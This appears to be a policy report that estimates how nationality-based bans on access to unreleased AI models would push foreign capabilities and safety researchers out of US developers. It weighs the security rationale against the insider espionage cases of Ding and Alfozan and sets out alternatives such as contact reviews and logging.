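The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, twice the number in the 2025 census, and a budget of £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth as much. The institute tests leading models before their release, and in April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos. But its researchers do not learn how the companies trained the models, so those who move there from a developer lose access to some knowledge and earn less.

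The institute was still recruiting red-teamers in September 2026, according to its advertisement *Misuse Red Team*. An American, Xander Davies, leads its red team, which suggests that the civil service's nationality rules are applied less strictly than they are written. The institute also funds research elsewhere through its Alignment Project, which had raised £27 million by February 2026 and was funding 60 projects, an average of at most about £450,000 each. A grant of that size could pay a small university team for a year or two, but it doesn't create a permanent job.

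Google DeepMind is the other large safety employer in London, and it has a research agreement with the AI Security Institute. The only available estimate of the size of DeepMind's safety team is the census figure of 30, which is probably too low. The company is also one of the few employers outside the United States and China where a safety researcher can work beside people who train frontier models.

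The Star lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore as countries with similar government institutes. The British institute calls itself the largest and best-funded team of its kind, so each of the others presumably has fewer than 100 technical staff, and some may have only a handful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also has contributors from the Alan Turing Institute and Apollo Research in Britain, Mila in Montreal and the KIRA Center in Germany. Singapore has a safety hub, a shared workplace for researchers from different organisations. Together, these places could employ dozens of people who left the United States, but probably not hundreds within a year or two.

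### Safety research in China

Chinese safety research has grown quickly. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), an earlier Concordia AI report, counted nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of frontier AI and 11 key research groups. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the July 2026 edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, and named 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. The census's 10 positions at one Chinese group are therefore a serious undercount.

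The podcast notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* put the comparable output of the United States and other English-speaking countries at 50 to a few hundred papers a month. That range is too wide to rank countries by, and the number of papers is a poor guide to the number of jobs. For example, a professor whose doctoral students write two safety papers a year may have no position to offer a researcher returning from San Francisco.

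China has almost no independent non-profits like those that employ many American safety researchers. Nick Corvino, in an essay cited by EconoTimes, blames limited philanthropy and a shortage of established full-time roles. Foreign charities can't easily fill the gap, because Chinese law requires them to register an office or work through a Chinese partner. Most safety researchers in China follow ordinary academic careers, which don't suit someone who wants to spend three years at a small organisation testing an unusual idea.

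Several institutions have nevertheless grown or started recently. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about a tenth of the papers and, as *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports, has published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results. The Beijing AI Safety Institute has released a security audit tool for the AI agent OpenClaw, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. The Carnegie Endowment reports that in February 2025 China also launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to the foreign institutes. Its Chinese name describes it as a research network, so it may employ few people directly. Tsinghua University opened a safety hub in July 2026, and its founding board includes a European professor who is moving to Beijing, according to The Cognitive Revolution. The professor's move is a single exception to China's difficulty in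 attracting foreigners.

Chinese companies offer fewer safety posts. CMLKevin and Sun estimate that each of the main developers has 5 to 10 people working on alignment and reducing harm, or 45 to 90 across nine companies. They had some reason to emphasise the shortage, because they were seeking partners and donations for a project to address it, but the companies' publications also suggest small teams. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a SemiAnalysis study of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. The researchers could match published safety results to only 31 of the models. The companies may have tested others privately, and the sample includes models from years when few developers anywhere published such results.

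ByteDance may be starting to change this. In October 2026 its research unit, Seed, created a safety and alignment team and advertised 10 posts in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, offering computing power comparable to that of its frontier-model teams (AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026)). Caixin reports that the team will also guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A Chinese tester who lost work on these risks at an American developer in California could therefore find similar work in Beijing. The San Jose posts would let some safety researchers join a Chinese company without moving.

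### Two researchers under the same ban

Suppose the United States permanently bars foreign persons from using American developers' unreleased models. Hannah, a British interpretability researcher, and Jun, a Chinese reinforcement-learning engineer, work for the same developer in San Francisco on H-1B visas. Hannah looks inside models for patterns that precede a false answer. Jun trains models by rewarding them for completing programming tasks.

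Hannah and Jun both lose access to the next model on the first day. Hannah moves her experiments to a model the company has already released. Her results become less useful, since the next model may deceive people in new ways, but she still has a job. Jun's work was to improve the next model, and the company has little reason to pay him to improve an old one. It offers him a job working on customer support tools, which he may accept for a while.

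Hannah and Jun would both be exempt from the ban once they had green cards. Hannah's queue is probably shorter because she was born in Britain, so she has a good reason to wait. Jun may have to wait years. If the company dismissed him, he would have little time to find another sponsor, and every other American frontier developer would be under the same ban. He could join a university or a start-up that adapts downloadable models. If he wanted to keep training frontier models, he would probably have to move to China.

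Hannah has more ways to stay in her field. A Berkeley non-profit could sponsor her, or she could return to Britain, where she would need no visa, and apply to the AI Security Institute or a university. She could continue most of her research there on downloadable models. So Jun is more likely to lose his role. Hannah could leave the US more easily but has less need to.

A red-teamer in Hannah's place would be worse off, because she would lose her main work at once and might not get it back by moving to the AI Security Institute. If the ban, like the June letter, made no exception for allied governments, the institute couldn't lawfully test the American models either.

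### Data that would settle the difference

A frontier developer could use its own records to answer much of the question of whether safety and capabilities researchers react differently to nationality-based measures. It would need each researcher's team, immigration status, citizenship, level of model access and pay, along with the date and destination of each departure. It could then compare foreign safety and capabilities researchers of similar age and pay, before and after a measure. Departures among American colleagues on the same teams would show how many people were leaving for other reasons. Anthropic could make this comparison for the June 2026 order and include foreign job offers that staff considered but declined. However, several developers would have to pool their records, because one company's safety team is too small for a reliable comparison.

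Outside researchers could track MATS alumni. Suppose 200 foreign alumni work in the United States and 5 percent leave in a normal year. That would average 10 departures a year, but the number would usually vary between 4 and 17 by chance. A measure that raised the rate by a quarter would add only two or three departures, too few to detect, while one that doubled the rate would probably be detectable. Tracking people who publish safety papers at ICLR and ICML would give a larger sample, and other authors from the same universities and companies could serve as a comparison group. In either study, the researchers would have to ask people about their citizenship and model access.

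## Working out an estimate

Until a developer shares its records, anyone estimating how many researchers a measure would move has to combine the ranges found so far, several of which are assumptions. The estimate takes six steps.

1. Name the measure: whom it binds, what they may no longer do and how long it lasts.
2. Count the exposed group, with separate figures for capabilities and safety researchers.
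3. Choose the mechanism: deterrence, displacement, pipeline loss or a combination.
4. Set low, central and high values for each rate.
5. Divide the leavers among destinations.
6. State the uncertainty and mark which inputs are assumptions.

The wording of the measure can change the estimate more than any later calculation, because a rule on raw model weights applies to far fewer people than a rule on all unreleased models.

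### Deterrence

A measure deters when it makes people leave without forbidding their work, as the China Initiative may have done. The number of extra leavers over T years is:

N × e × [exp(−hT) − exp(−mhT)]

N is the number of researchers on staff, and e is the share of them exposed to the measure. The baseline departure rate h is the share who leave the country in a normal year, and the multiplier m is the departure rate under the measure divided by h. If people leave at a steady rate, the share still in the country after T years is exp(−hT) without the measure and exp(−mhT) with it, where exp is the exponential function.

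Suppose 1,000 researchers are exposed, h is 2.3 percent, the multiplier m is 1.75 and the measure lasts three years. At the end, 886 of them would still be in the country, compared with 933 without the measure, so it causes about 47 extra departures. The central multiplier of 1.25 gives 16, and the low one of 1.1 gives 6. A quicker calculation, N × e × h × (m − 1) × T, gives 52 for a multiplier of 1.75. This is slightly too high because it applies the departure rates to all 1,000 researchers throughout, including those who have already left.

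The annual departure rate of 2.3 percent comes from Sheehan and Zhuang's data on a hundred careers, with a statistical range of 1.3 to 3.9 percent. Older data on doctorates provide a rough check. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions reports that more than nine in ten Chinese nationals who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the country five years later, which implies that at most 2.1 percent left each year. For more recent graduates the share still in the country was only about 83 percent, which implies about 3.7 percent a year. Both rates fall inside the range, though the higher one fits recent graduates better than settled staff.

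The estimate depends heavily on how long the measure lasts. The June 2026 order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so T was about 0.05 years. For every 1,000 exposed researchers, the formula gives 0.3 extra leavers at the central multiplier and 0.9 at the high one. The absence of documented departures is therefore what the formula predicts. The formula assumes that fear ends with the measure, which may be wrong if researchers expect another order.

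### Displacement

When a rule takes away people's work, the number of leavers is:

N × e × d × q

Here e is the share of researchers bound by the rule, d is the share of those who lose their role, and q is the share of those displaced researchers who leave the country but would otherwise have stayed.

The definition of q excludes researchers who would have left the country anyway. At a baseline of 2.3 percent a year, about 7 in every 100 researchers would leave over three years. A company that saw 25 of 100 displaced researchers go abroad in that time should therefore enter 18 percent.

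No study has measured d or q for AI researchers, so both are assumptions. For a ban without exceptions, d can be set to the share of researchers who need unreleased models, which is higher in capabilities work than in safety work. If BIS licensed half of those affected, d would fall by half, though researchers would be displaced while they waited for an answer.

About half of Germany's dismissed academics had left the country within two years, so 50 percent over three years is a high value of q for people who are not fleeing persecution. The low value of 10 percent would apply if most displaced researchers found other American jobs and lawful status.

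### Pipeline loss

The intake calculation for visa limits can also be applied to hostility. Suppose hostility deters 15 percent of 1,000 Chinese doctoral students a year and other students fill half of their places. At the rates used earlier, with 80 percent completing their degrees and 87 percent of graduates staying, the country loses 52 researchers from each intake.

A three-year campaign affects three intakes, or about 157 people. The last of them would have graduated seven years after the campaign began. If one in ten would have joined a frontier developer, those developers lose about 16 recruits.

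Student numbers are a reasonable basis for estimating future hiring. The Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* reports that nearly four in five new H-1B holders in AI completed their education at American universities. The assumption about replacement is weaker. *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a 2023 letter in which Anthropic blamed a "domestic shortage of qualified STEM workers" for its difficulty in hiring AI experts. Anthropic was asking for more visas, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. But if it was right, fewer than half the lost places would go to people of equal ability.

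The share who stay may also be falling. *Coming Home*, from the Institute for China-America Studies, cites a recent survey in which Chinese students in scientific and technical programmes split roughly evenly between planning to stay and planning to go home. The article contrasts this with the 87 percent stay rate of a decade earlier, but that figure is for a different group, people who had earned doctorates.

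A lower stay rate has two opposite effects on the estimate. Each student refused a visa is a smaller loss, because she was less likely to stay. But if a measure itself cut the stay rate from 87 to 50 percent, about 300 of every 800 graduates each year would leave instead of staying. That is nearly six times the 52 lost through lower enrolment.

### Inputs for three measures

The estimate covers three measures, each lasting three years. The investigation campaign targets ties to China and frightens researchers of Chinese origin, including citizens. The listed-country ban bars nationals of China and a few other countries, such as Russia and Iran, from using unreleased models. The general ban bars every foreign person from using them, as the June order did for two models. Both bans exempt green-card holders, and neither allows licences.

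| Input | Capabilities (low / central / high) | Safety (low / central / high) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, researchers in the United States | 2,000 / 3,500 / 6,000 | 450 / 800 / 1,500 | Partial counts; assumed central values |
| e, of Chinese origin | 15 / 25 / 40% | 4 / 12 / 25% | Samples of authors; assumption for safety |
| e, foreign persons from listed countries | 5.5 / 14 / 27.5% | 2.2 / 7 / 16.5% | Assumption |
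| e, all foreign persons | 25 / 32 / 40% | 20 / 30 / 40% | Mostly assumption |
| h, baseline departure rate per year | 1.3 / 2.3 / 3.9% | Same | One sample of 100; assumed to fit safety researchers |
| m, multiplier | 1.1 / 1.25 / 1.75 | Same | Study of graduates; assumed high value |
| d, share who lose their role | 80 / 90 / 100% | 20 / 40 / 80% | Assumption |
| q, listed-country ban | 10 / 25 / 50% | 10 / 20 / 50% | Assumption |
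| q, general ban | 10 / 20 / 50% | 10 / 25 / 50% | Assumption |

The central figure of 3,500 capabilities researchers means about 700 at each of the five largest developers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 staff on September 30, 2026. If Anthropic is typical, 700 researchers would be about 13 percent of a developer's staff. That seems plausible for a company with many sales and support staff, but the true share could easily be twice as high.

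The estimate for safety researchers starts from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which lists 604 active technical staff worldwide. One reader noticed that the author had revised the figures for earlier years upwards each time, and calculated that the current total might be 50 to 100 percent too low. The author called this a good observation and gave other possible reasons for the revisions. Correcting for an undercount of that size, taking the American share and adding a year's growth gives about 640 to 850 people, so 800 is a reasonable central value.

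Evidence on e is poor, so people rely on impressions. 凤凰网 reports that after OpenAI launched an image model in April 2026, viewers on social media judged that at least half of the young Asian researchers around Sam Altman were ethnically Chinese. The livestream couldn't show which of them were citizens and which held visas, so such impressions may put e too high. Official data can put it too low. EIG estimates that H-1B workers make up 4.3 percent of the whole American AI workforce, but that workforce is much broader than the research staff of a few companies, and the H-1B is only one of the visas they use. Using 4.3 percent as the value of e for all foreign persons would shrink the estimate for the general ban to about a seventh of its size.

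The central value of q is higher for capabilities researchers under the listed-country ban because China has far more capabilities jobs than safety jobs. It is higher for safety researchers under the general ban because they have better prospects in other countries.

Both bans also frighten people they do not displace, such as a naturalised engineer from Wuhan who expects the next rule to cover citizens. The estimate therefore uses the deterrence formula for the remaining researchers of Chinese or other targeted origin and, under the general ban, for everyone else of foreign origin. Using the same h and m for Indians and Europeans is an assumption, because the evidence for both values comes from Chinese researchers.

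### Results

The low column combines all the low inputs, and the high column combines all the high ones. The assumed share of departing Chinese researchers who go to China is 75 percent for capabilities researchers and 70 percent for safety researchers, because safety jobs there are scarcer. Everyone else who leaves is counted as going to other countries, since few foreigners move to China. The last column gives central values for people who would have joined the same employers but never arrive.

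| Measure and group | Extra leavers: low | Central | High | To China (central) | To other countries (central) | Newcomers missing after 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation campaign, capabilities | 1 | 14 | 180 | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Investigation campaign, safety | 0 | 2 | 28 | 1 | <1 | 2 |
| Listed-country ban, capabilities | 10 | 120 | 900 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| Listed-country ban, safety | 0 | 6 | 115 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
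| General ban, capabilities | 45 | 220 | 1,300 | 80 | 140 | 55 |
| General ban, safety | 2 | 29 | 270 | 4 | 25 | 9 |

The estimates of missing newcomers under the two bans also depend on a guess that a ban would keep away 30 percent of the targeted students, twice the fall measured after 2016. The estimate for the general ban further assumes that as many AI doctoral students come from other foreign countries as from China, and that 74 percent of them would have stayed, which is the average Xie and colleagues give for all foreign doctorate holders for 2005 to 2015. These figures leave out foreign graduates who come anyway but cannot take a frontier job while the ban lasts.

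Extending a ban from the listed countries to all foreign persons nearly doubles the number of capabilities researchers who leave, but almost all of the additional leavers go to countries other than China. The number of safety researchers who leave rises almost fivefold, because few foreigners in that field seem to be Chinese. If half of those going to countries other than China chose Britain, which has more than half the safety posts outside the United States, about a dozen would arrive there over three years.

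In every central case, most displaced researchers do not emigrate. Under the general ban, about 1,000 capabilities researchers lose their roles, and about 200 of them leave the country. The other 800 stay in America but no longer help to build frontier models. A government that tracked only emigration would count the 6 percent of capabilities researchers who leave, not the full 29 percent who lose their roles. Among safety researchers, 4 percent leave and 12 percent lose their roles.

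In the central case, an investigation campaign drives out few people, and the developers lose about as many future recruits as current staff. Headcounts also don't include the work that frightened people stop doing. If output among the 875 exposed capabilities researchers fell by 8 percent, as it did among Chinese scientists after 2016, that would equal losing 70 people, five times the number who leave.

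The gap between the low and high columns exaggerates the uncertainty, because reaching either one would require every input to err in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some cancel out. The usual rule for a product is to take the logarithm of each input's ratio to its central value, square it, add the squares and take the square root. For capabilities researchers under the investigation campaign, this narrows the range from 1–180 to about 4–55. Under the general ban, the number who leave after losing their roles is about 80 to 600 in capabilities and 6 to 80 in safety. Some errors probably go together, which would make the true ranges somewhat wider. For example, if companies had few other jobs to offer, both d and q would be high.

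### Which input matters most

In the next table, one input at a time moves from its low to its high value while the others stay at their central values. The two columns for the general ban count only people who leave after losing their roles.

| Input changed | Investigation campaign, capabilities (central 14) | General ban, capabilities (central 202) | General ban, safety (central 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
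| N, researchers | 8–24 | 115–346 | 14–45 |
| e, exposed share | 8–22 | 158–252 | 16–32 |
| h, baseline rate | 8–22 | – | – |
| m, multiplier | 6–41 | – | – |
| T, from 1 to 5 years | 5–22 | – | – |
| d, share who lose their role | – | 179–224 | 12–48 |
| q, share who then leave | – | 101–504 | 10–48 |

The estimate for the investigation campaign depends most on the multiplier. For capabilities researchers under a ban, it depends most on q, the share of displaced people who leave the country. For safety researchers, d matters about as much as q, because nobody knows how many of them need unreleased models.

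Developers could easily determine N, e and d from their own records. Even with exact figures for all three, the central estimate for capabilities researchers would range from about 100 to 500, because q would remain unknown until a ban had lasted long enough for people to move.

Asking staff whether they have applied for a job abroad would be more useful than asking whether they have thought about leaving, because applying takes effort and far more people think about leaving than go. A company would still have to ask both before and after a measure to learn what it changed.

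### Common mistakes

Treating a raw rise as the effect of a measure is probably the most common mistake. In Xie and colleagues' preprint, 196 engineers and computer scientists moved to China in 2018 and 298 moved in 2021. Dividing 298 by 196 gives an m of 1.52, which would mean the investigation campaign drives out 29 capabilities researchers. But if the earlier percentage growth had continued, 278 would have moved in 2021 without the campaign. Dividing by 278 instead gives an m of 1.07, and the campaign would drive out four. Comparing counts that cover different groups causes similar trouble. ICAS lists 2,621 departures for 2021 in the same table as 50 tenure-track scholars for the first half of 2025, and those two numbers can't show a trend.

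A related error is to treat a share built up over whole careers as a yearly rate. The Carnegie Endowment gives the United States a "talent retention rate" of 89 percent. This appears to be the share of researchers with American first degrees who were working in the United States in 2025, regardless of when the others left, so it does not mean that 11 percent leave each year. The figure also largely excludes the foreign researchers to whom a nationality rule would apply.

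An estimate can also easily count the same person as both displaced and deterred. A Chinese engineer who loses his role under the listed-country ban is already in the displacement formula, so he has to be excluded from the group to which the multiplier applies. Including him and others like him overstates the number of leavers by only seven at central values, but by more than 120 at high values.

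A headcount can also understate the loss if the people who leave are among the strongest researchers. One of the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's group founded Moonshot AI. Suppose a tenth of capabilities researchers produce half of the important results. If 14 people leave at random from a group of 3,500, the field loses 0.4 percent of its important results. If all 14 belong to the top tenth, it loses 2 percent. Random departures are the less likely case, because the strongest scientists have been returning to China more often than their weaker colleagues. The danger is greater in safety research, where two departures could end a small team's work on a subject few others study.

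Departure rates from universities may not apply to highly paid company staff. Xie and colleagues left people with industry jobs out of their survey analysis, so its results on fear and leaving describe professors. Many company researchers also have stock that gives them a reason to stay with their employer. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's stock-based pay rose by $1.9 billion in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. If the normal departure rate in companies were half the central value, the investigation campaign would drive out seven capabilities researchers rather than 14. Pay does less to keep researchers under a ban, because a researcher who loses his role may also lose the pay.

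Finally, some estimates ignore moves between American employers. If a rule bound only one developer, as the June order did, most displaced researchers could join a competitor nearby. Suppose 200 people lost their roles, and 150 moved to other American developers, 20 went abroad and 30 stayed at the company in other roles. The developer would lose 170 people and the country would lose 20. Counting all 170 as emigrants would put q at 85 percent, when the true figure is at most 10 percent.

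## What excluding people by nationality does for security, and the alternatives

A government might accept the losses estimated above if excluding foreign researchers kept valuable secrets safe. Anyone who copies a frontier model's weights gets the product of months of training, and the developer can't take the copy back. Training methods are even easier to take, because a researcher can remember them.

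Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). The Justice Department has also accused insiders of helping another government, alleging that two former Twitter employees passed private information about users to Saudi officials (*Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*).

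Coercion is the threat that employers can do least about without excluding people by nationality. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens to support state intelligence work, and a researcher in San Francisco may have parents in China, where the police can visit them. She could be loyal when she joins a company, pass every check, and face a threat to her family three years later. Vetting mostly examines past conduct, so it would miss her. Exclusion would keep her out, and someone can support it without believing that she or anyone else is disloyal.

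### Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. During the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then began founding his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and he applied to a government talent scheme in Shanghai.

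In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of that and threw out the espionage convictions on August 20, but upheld the theft convictions (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as saying that the evidence merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

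On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and in October the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The acquittals make Ding a poor example of a spy recruited by a state. They weaken the argument for exclusion less, because his ties to China still gave him investors and a market that most American engineers would lack. His short sentence also supports the view that companies should prevent thefts rather than rely on courts to deter them. The 2022 licensing exemption for chip technology relies on companies to protect their own secrets. Google had strong reasons to protect its secrets, yet Ding uploaded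 files for about a year.

The case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, is still open. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a company security team found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on September 30, 2026. Security cameras allegedly filmed Alfozan looking for it on October 5. The FBI arrested him on October 9, and prosecutors charged him with secretly recording conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

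Prosecutors had not charged Alfozan with espionage or theft of trade secrets by late November. A magistrate judge first ordered him held as a flight risk (Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). On November 24 the same judge granted release on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), a blog post relaying CNBC, quotes a defence motion saying that prosecutors admitted they had found no new evidence of either. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. They then asked the court to send him back to jail and planned to argue for this at a hearing on December 3 (KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of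 Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

### Whom a ban would have covered

The Arabic news report *مهندس سابق في OpenAI متهم بالتجسس لصالح السعودية* (المنتصف نت, 2026) describes Alfozan as a US permanent resident, but Forlini notes that the FBI did not specify his status. If the report is right, a rule limited to foreign persons would not have applied to him. A ban on nationals of China, Russia and Iran would not have covered him whatever his status, because he is Saudi.

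Either ban would also have restricted the wrong kind of access. Prosecutors accuse Alfozan of recording executives in a meeting room, which requires access to the building but not to a model. Ding took files about chips and data centres. To stop either man, a government would have had to keep him out of the company, or at least away from much more than unreleased models.

Other recent cases, mostly outside AI companies, involve people whom rules on foreign persons don't cover:

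| Person | Status | Case | Covered by a ban on foreign persons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Chinese national | Convicted of stealing Google's chip and data-centre secrets | Yes, unless he had a green card |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan | Saudi national, reportedly with a green card | Charged with secretly recording conversations at OpenAI | Probably not |
| Chenguang Gong | US and Chinese citizen | Sentenced to 46 months for stealing missile-detection technology | No |
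| Yuance Chen | Chinese national with a green card | Charged with acting as an agent of the Chinese government | No |
| Hon Ning Ho and Brian Raymond | US citizens | Charged, along with two Chinese nationals, with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China | No |

Gong transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer, according to the Justice Department. The department alleges that Chen and another man tried to recruit members of the US armed forces. Its *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes the chip case. These cases show that a green card or a passport ends the legal restriction without ending the risk, but they are too few to show what share of spies are foreign persons.

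A supporter of exclusion could propose widening the ban to everyone born in certain countries. That would have covered more of the people in the table, but it would also greatly enlarge the exposed group. It would bar American citizens because of their birthplace, which courts would be much less likely to allow.

### How many innocent people for each spy

Almost everyone a nationality rule excludes is innocent, even if nationality strongly indicates risk. As an invented example, suppose American developers employ 5,000 researchers, 1,000 of them citizens of a hostile country, and 2 of the other 4,000 will pass secrets to a foreign state.

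If nationality makes no difference, the 1,000 people include half a spy on average, so a ban excludes 1,999 innocent people for each spy it stops. If nationality raises the odds of being a spy tenfold, from 1:1,999 to 10:1,999, about five of the 1,000 are spies, and the ban excludes about 200 innocent people for each one.

| Assumption | Spies stopped | Innocent people excluded per spy stopped | Spies left |
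|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality makes no difference | 0.5 | 1,999 | 2 |
| Nationality raises the odds tenfold | 5 | 200 | 2 |
| Tenfold, but half of the 1,000 have green cards and are exempt | 2.5 | 200 | 4.5 |
| Tenfold, and the hostile state replaces half the excluded spies with people the ban doesn't cover | 2.5 | 400 | 4.5 |

In the tenfold case, critics can point to the 995 innocent people who lose their access, while supporters can point out that the ban removes five of seven spies, which few other security measures could be expected to do.

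Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on the value of what a spy would take. If each exclusion costs $1 million in lost work and recruitment, the ban costs $200 million per spy excluded in the tenfold case and $2 billion if nationality makes no difference. The weights of a new frontier model might be worth either price, but most insiders never have access to them. Stolen weights also lose value quickly. Chinese developers already release models that rank alongside American flagships, so a theft might save them months rather than years.

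Nobody knows how much nationality changes the odds that someone is a spy. Chinese nationals are probably much more likely than others to spy for China, since Chinese intelligence officers can most easily approach people who share their language and whose relatives they can reach. Prosecution records can't be used to measure the difference, because investigators under the China Initiative looked specifically for ties to China, and because the records omit spies who weren't caught.

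Supporters have a better case for a narrow ban. If only one researcher in ten can access raw weights, a ban limited to those roles would affect about 100 of the 1,000. It would still exclude 200 innocent people for each spy, but most of the 100 could move to other work at the same company, and the ban would protect the files whose loss would do the most harm.

### Routes that stay open

A state that loses its insiders can still hack a developer from abroad, where American employment rules are irrelevant. It can also pay or blackmail a US citizen, or use distillation, which requires only customer accounts. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that the White House has accused China of distillation on an industrial scale.

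Exclusion could still make theft harder despite these alternatives, even if it prevents few thefts. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities but not its weights or training code, and hacking a well-defended company may be much harder than persuading an employee. Exclusion helps less at a developer with weak computer security, where attackers have easier ways in.

Exclusion also sends knowledge abroad legally. In the central estimate for a ban on listed countries, about 80 capabilities researchers move to China over three years. They can help a Chinese developer without stealing any files, because they have tacit knowledge of how to run large experiments. Supporters can fairly argue that excluding an actual spy limits the loss, since the spy leaves with only what they know today and could otherwise have passed on secrets for years. But in the example above, about 199 of every 200 researchers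 would never have passed on anything if they had stayed.

A ban could also make threats harder to discover. If police in Wuhan visit a researcher's family, she is the best source of information about it. But she has good reason not to report the visit if she expects that doing so would end her career and those of her Chinese colleagues.

### What a developer could do instead

Khawam and Schnabel propose in Just Security that developers adapt the technology control plans that weapons, aircraft and chip companies have used for decades. BIS looks for six elements in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. The idea is to check people more strictly the more damage their access could do.

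A developer would first sort jobs into levels. For most employees, it would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on government lists of restricted people. It would review the foreign contacts of those who query unreleased models or test for dangerous capabilities. The few who could move raw weights or switch off safeguards would complete a detailed questionnaire and face continuous vetting, based on the government's guidelines for security clearances. The Security Level 5 Task Force, which has drafted a security standard for AI, proposes a similar arrangement.

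This would take more work than the proposal suggests. Most of a developer's employees may need only light checks, but nearly all of its capabilities researchers use unreleased models and so would need the contact review. A company with 700 such researchers could need more than 600 reviews, plus renewals and reviews of new hires. If the company reviewed only foreigners, it would miss people like Gong and risk breaking the law against national-origin discrimination. Reviewing everyone with the same access avoids both problems but costs more.

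#### Contacts instead of passports

Section 126.18 of the arms-export rules, which does not treat nationality alone as a bar to weapons data, is a model for the contact review. An organization can qualify for certain transfers by screening its employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties.

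Such a review might have flagged both Ding and Alfozan. Ding was running a Chinese company while he worked for Google. Prosecutors allege that a member of the Saudi royal family often exchanged WhatsApp messages with Alfozan and was recruiting him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to WIRED's reporting as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* also reports an allegation that a Saudi military official bought Alfozan's family plane tickets home after the arrest.

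However, an employer can't read private messages, and Ding kept his Chinese companies secret. The review would depend heavily on honest answers, and spies have the most reason not to give them. Still, a false answer gives the employer grounds for dismissal once the truth comes out. An employer that looks for business registrations and investor presentations can also find them more easily than private messages.

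The review can also turn back into a test of nationality. A researcher who calls her mother in Chengdu every Sunday has continuing contact with a Chinese national. If reviewers treat such contact as a warning sign, they will flag almost every Chinese employee. To avoid this, they would have to separate ordinary family contact from contact with officials, unexplained money and undisclosed jobs. A job offer from abroad is also weak evidence of spying, since Chinese and Gulf employers openly recruit AI researchers who have done nothing wrong.

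#### Logs and physical security

Companies in other industries record who opens which file. Just Security recommends that AI developers record employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that no file contains. The records would discourage misuse, help investigators and allow a company to report its own violations.

Logs work only if someone examines them in time, and a log of model use would not reveal a photograph of a screen or a recorder behind a television. Logs also create a new target, because a complete record of weapons-related questions and answers would be dangerous if it leaked. Researchers may avoid legitimate questions that look odd if they think a security officer will misunderstand them, and safety testers' questions look the oddest.

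OpenAI found the recorder through a specialised physical search that looked routine, a method that doesn't depend on anyone's nationality. The FBI says that Alfozan had also asked a productivity tool about meeting rooms and where executives met, so records from ordinary software may help to reconstruct what happened. But the alleged return visit on October 5 came five days after OpenAI found the device. A company can be slow to block access even after it discovers a problem, though OpenAI was also coordinating with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation.

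#### Licences for the hard cases

Some jobs would still require deemed-export licences, whose main drawback is delay. BIS can make approval depend on the safeguards in the company's plan.

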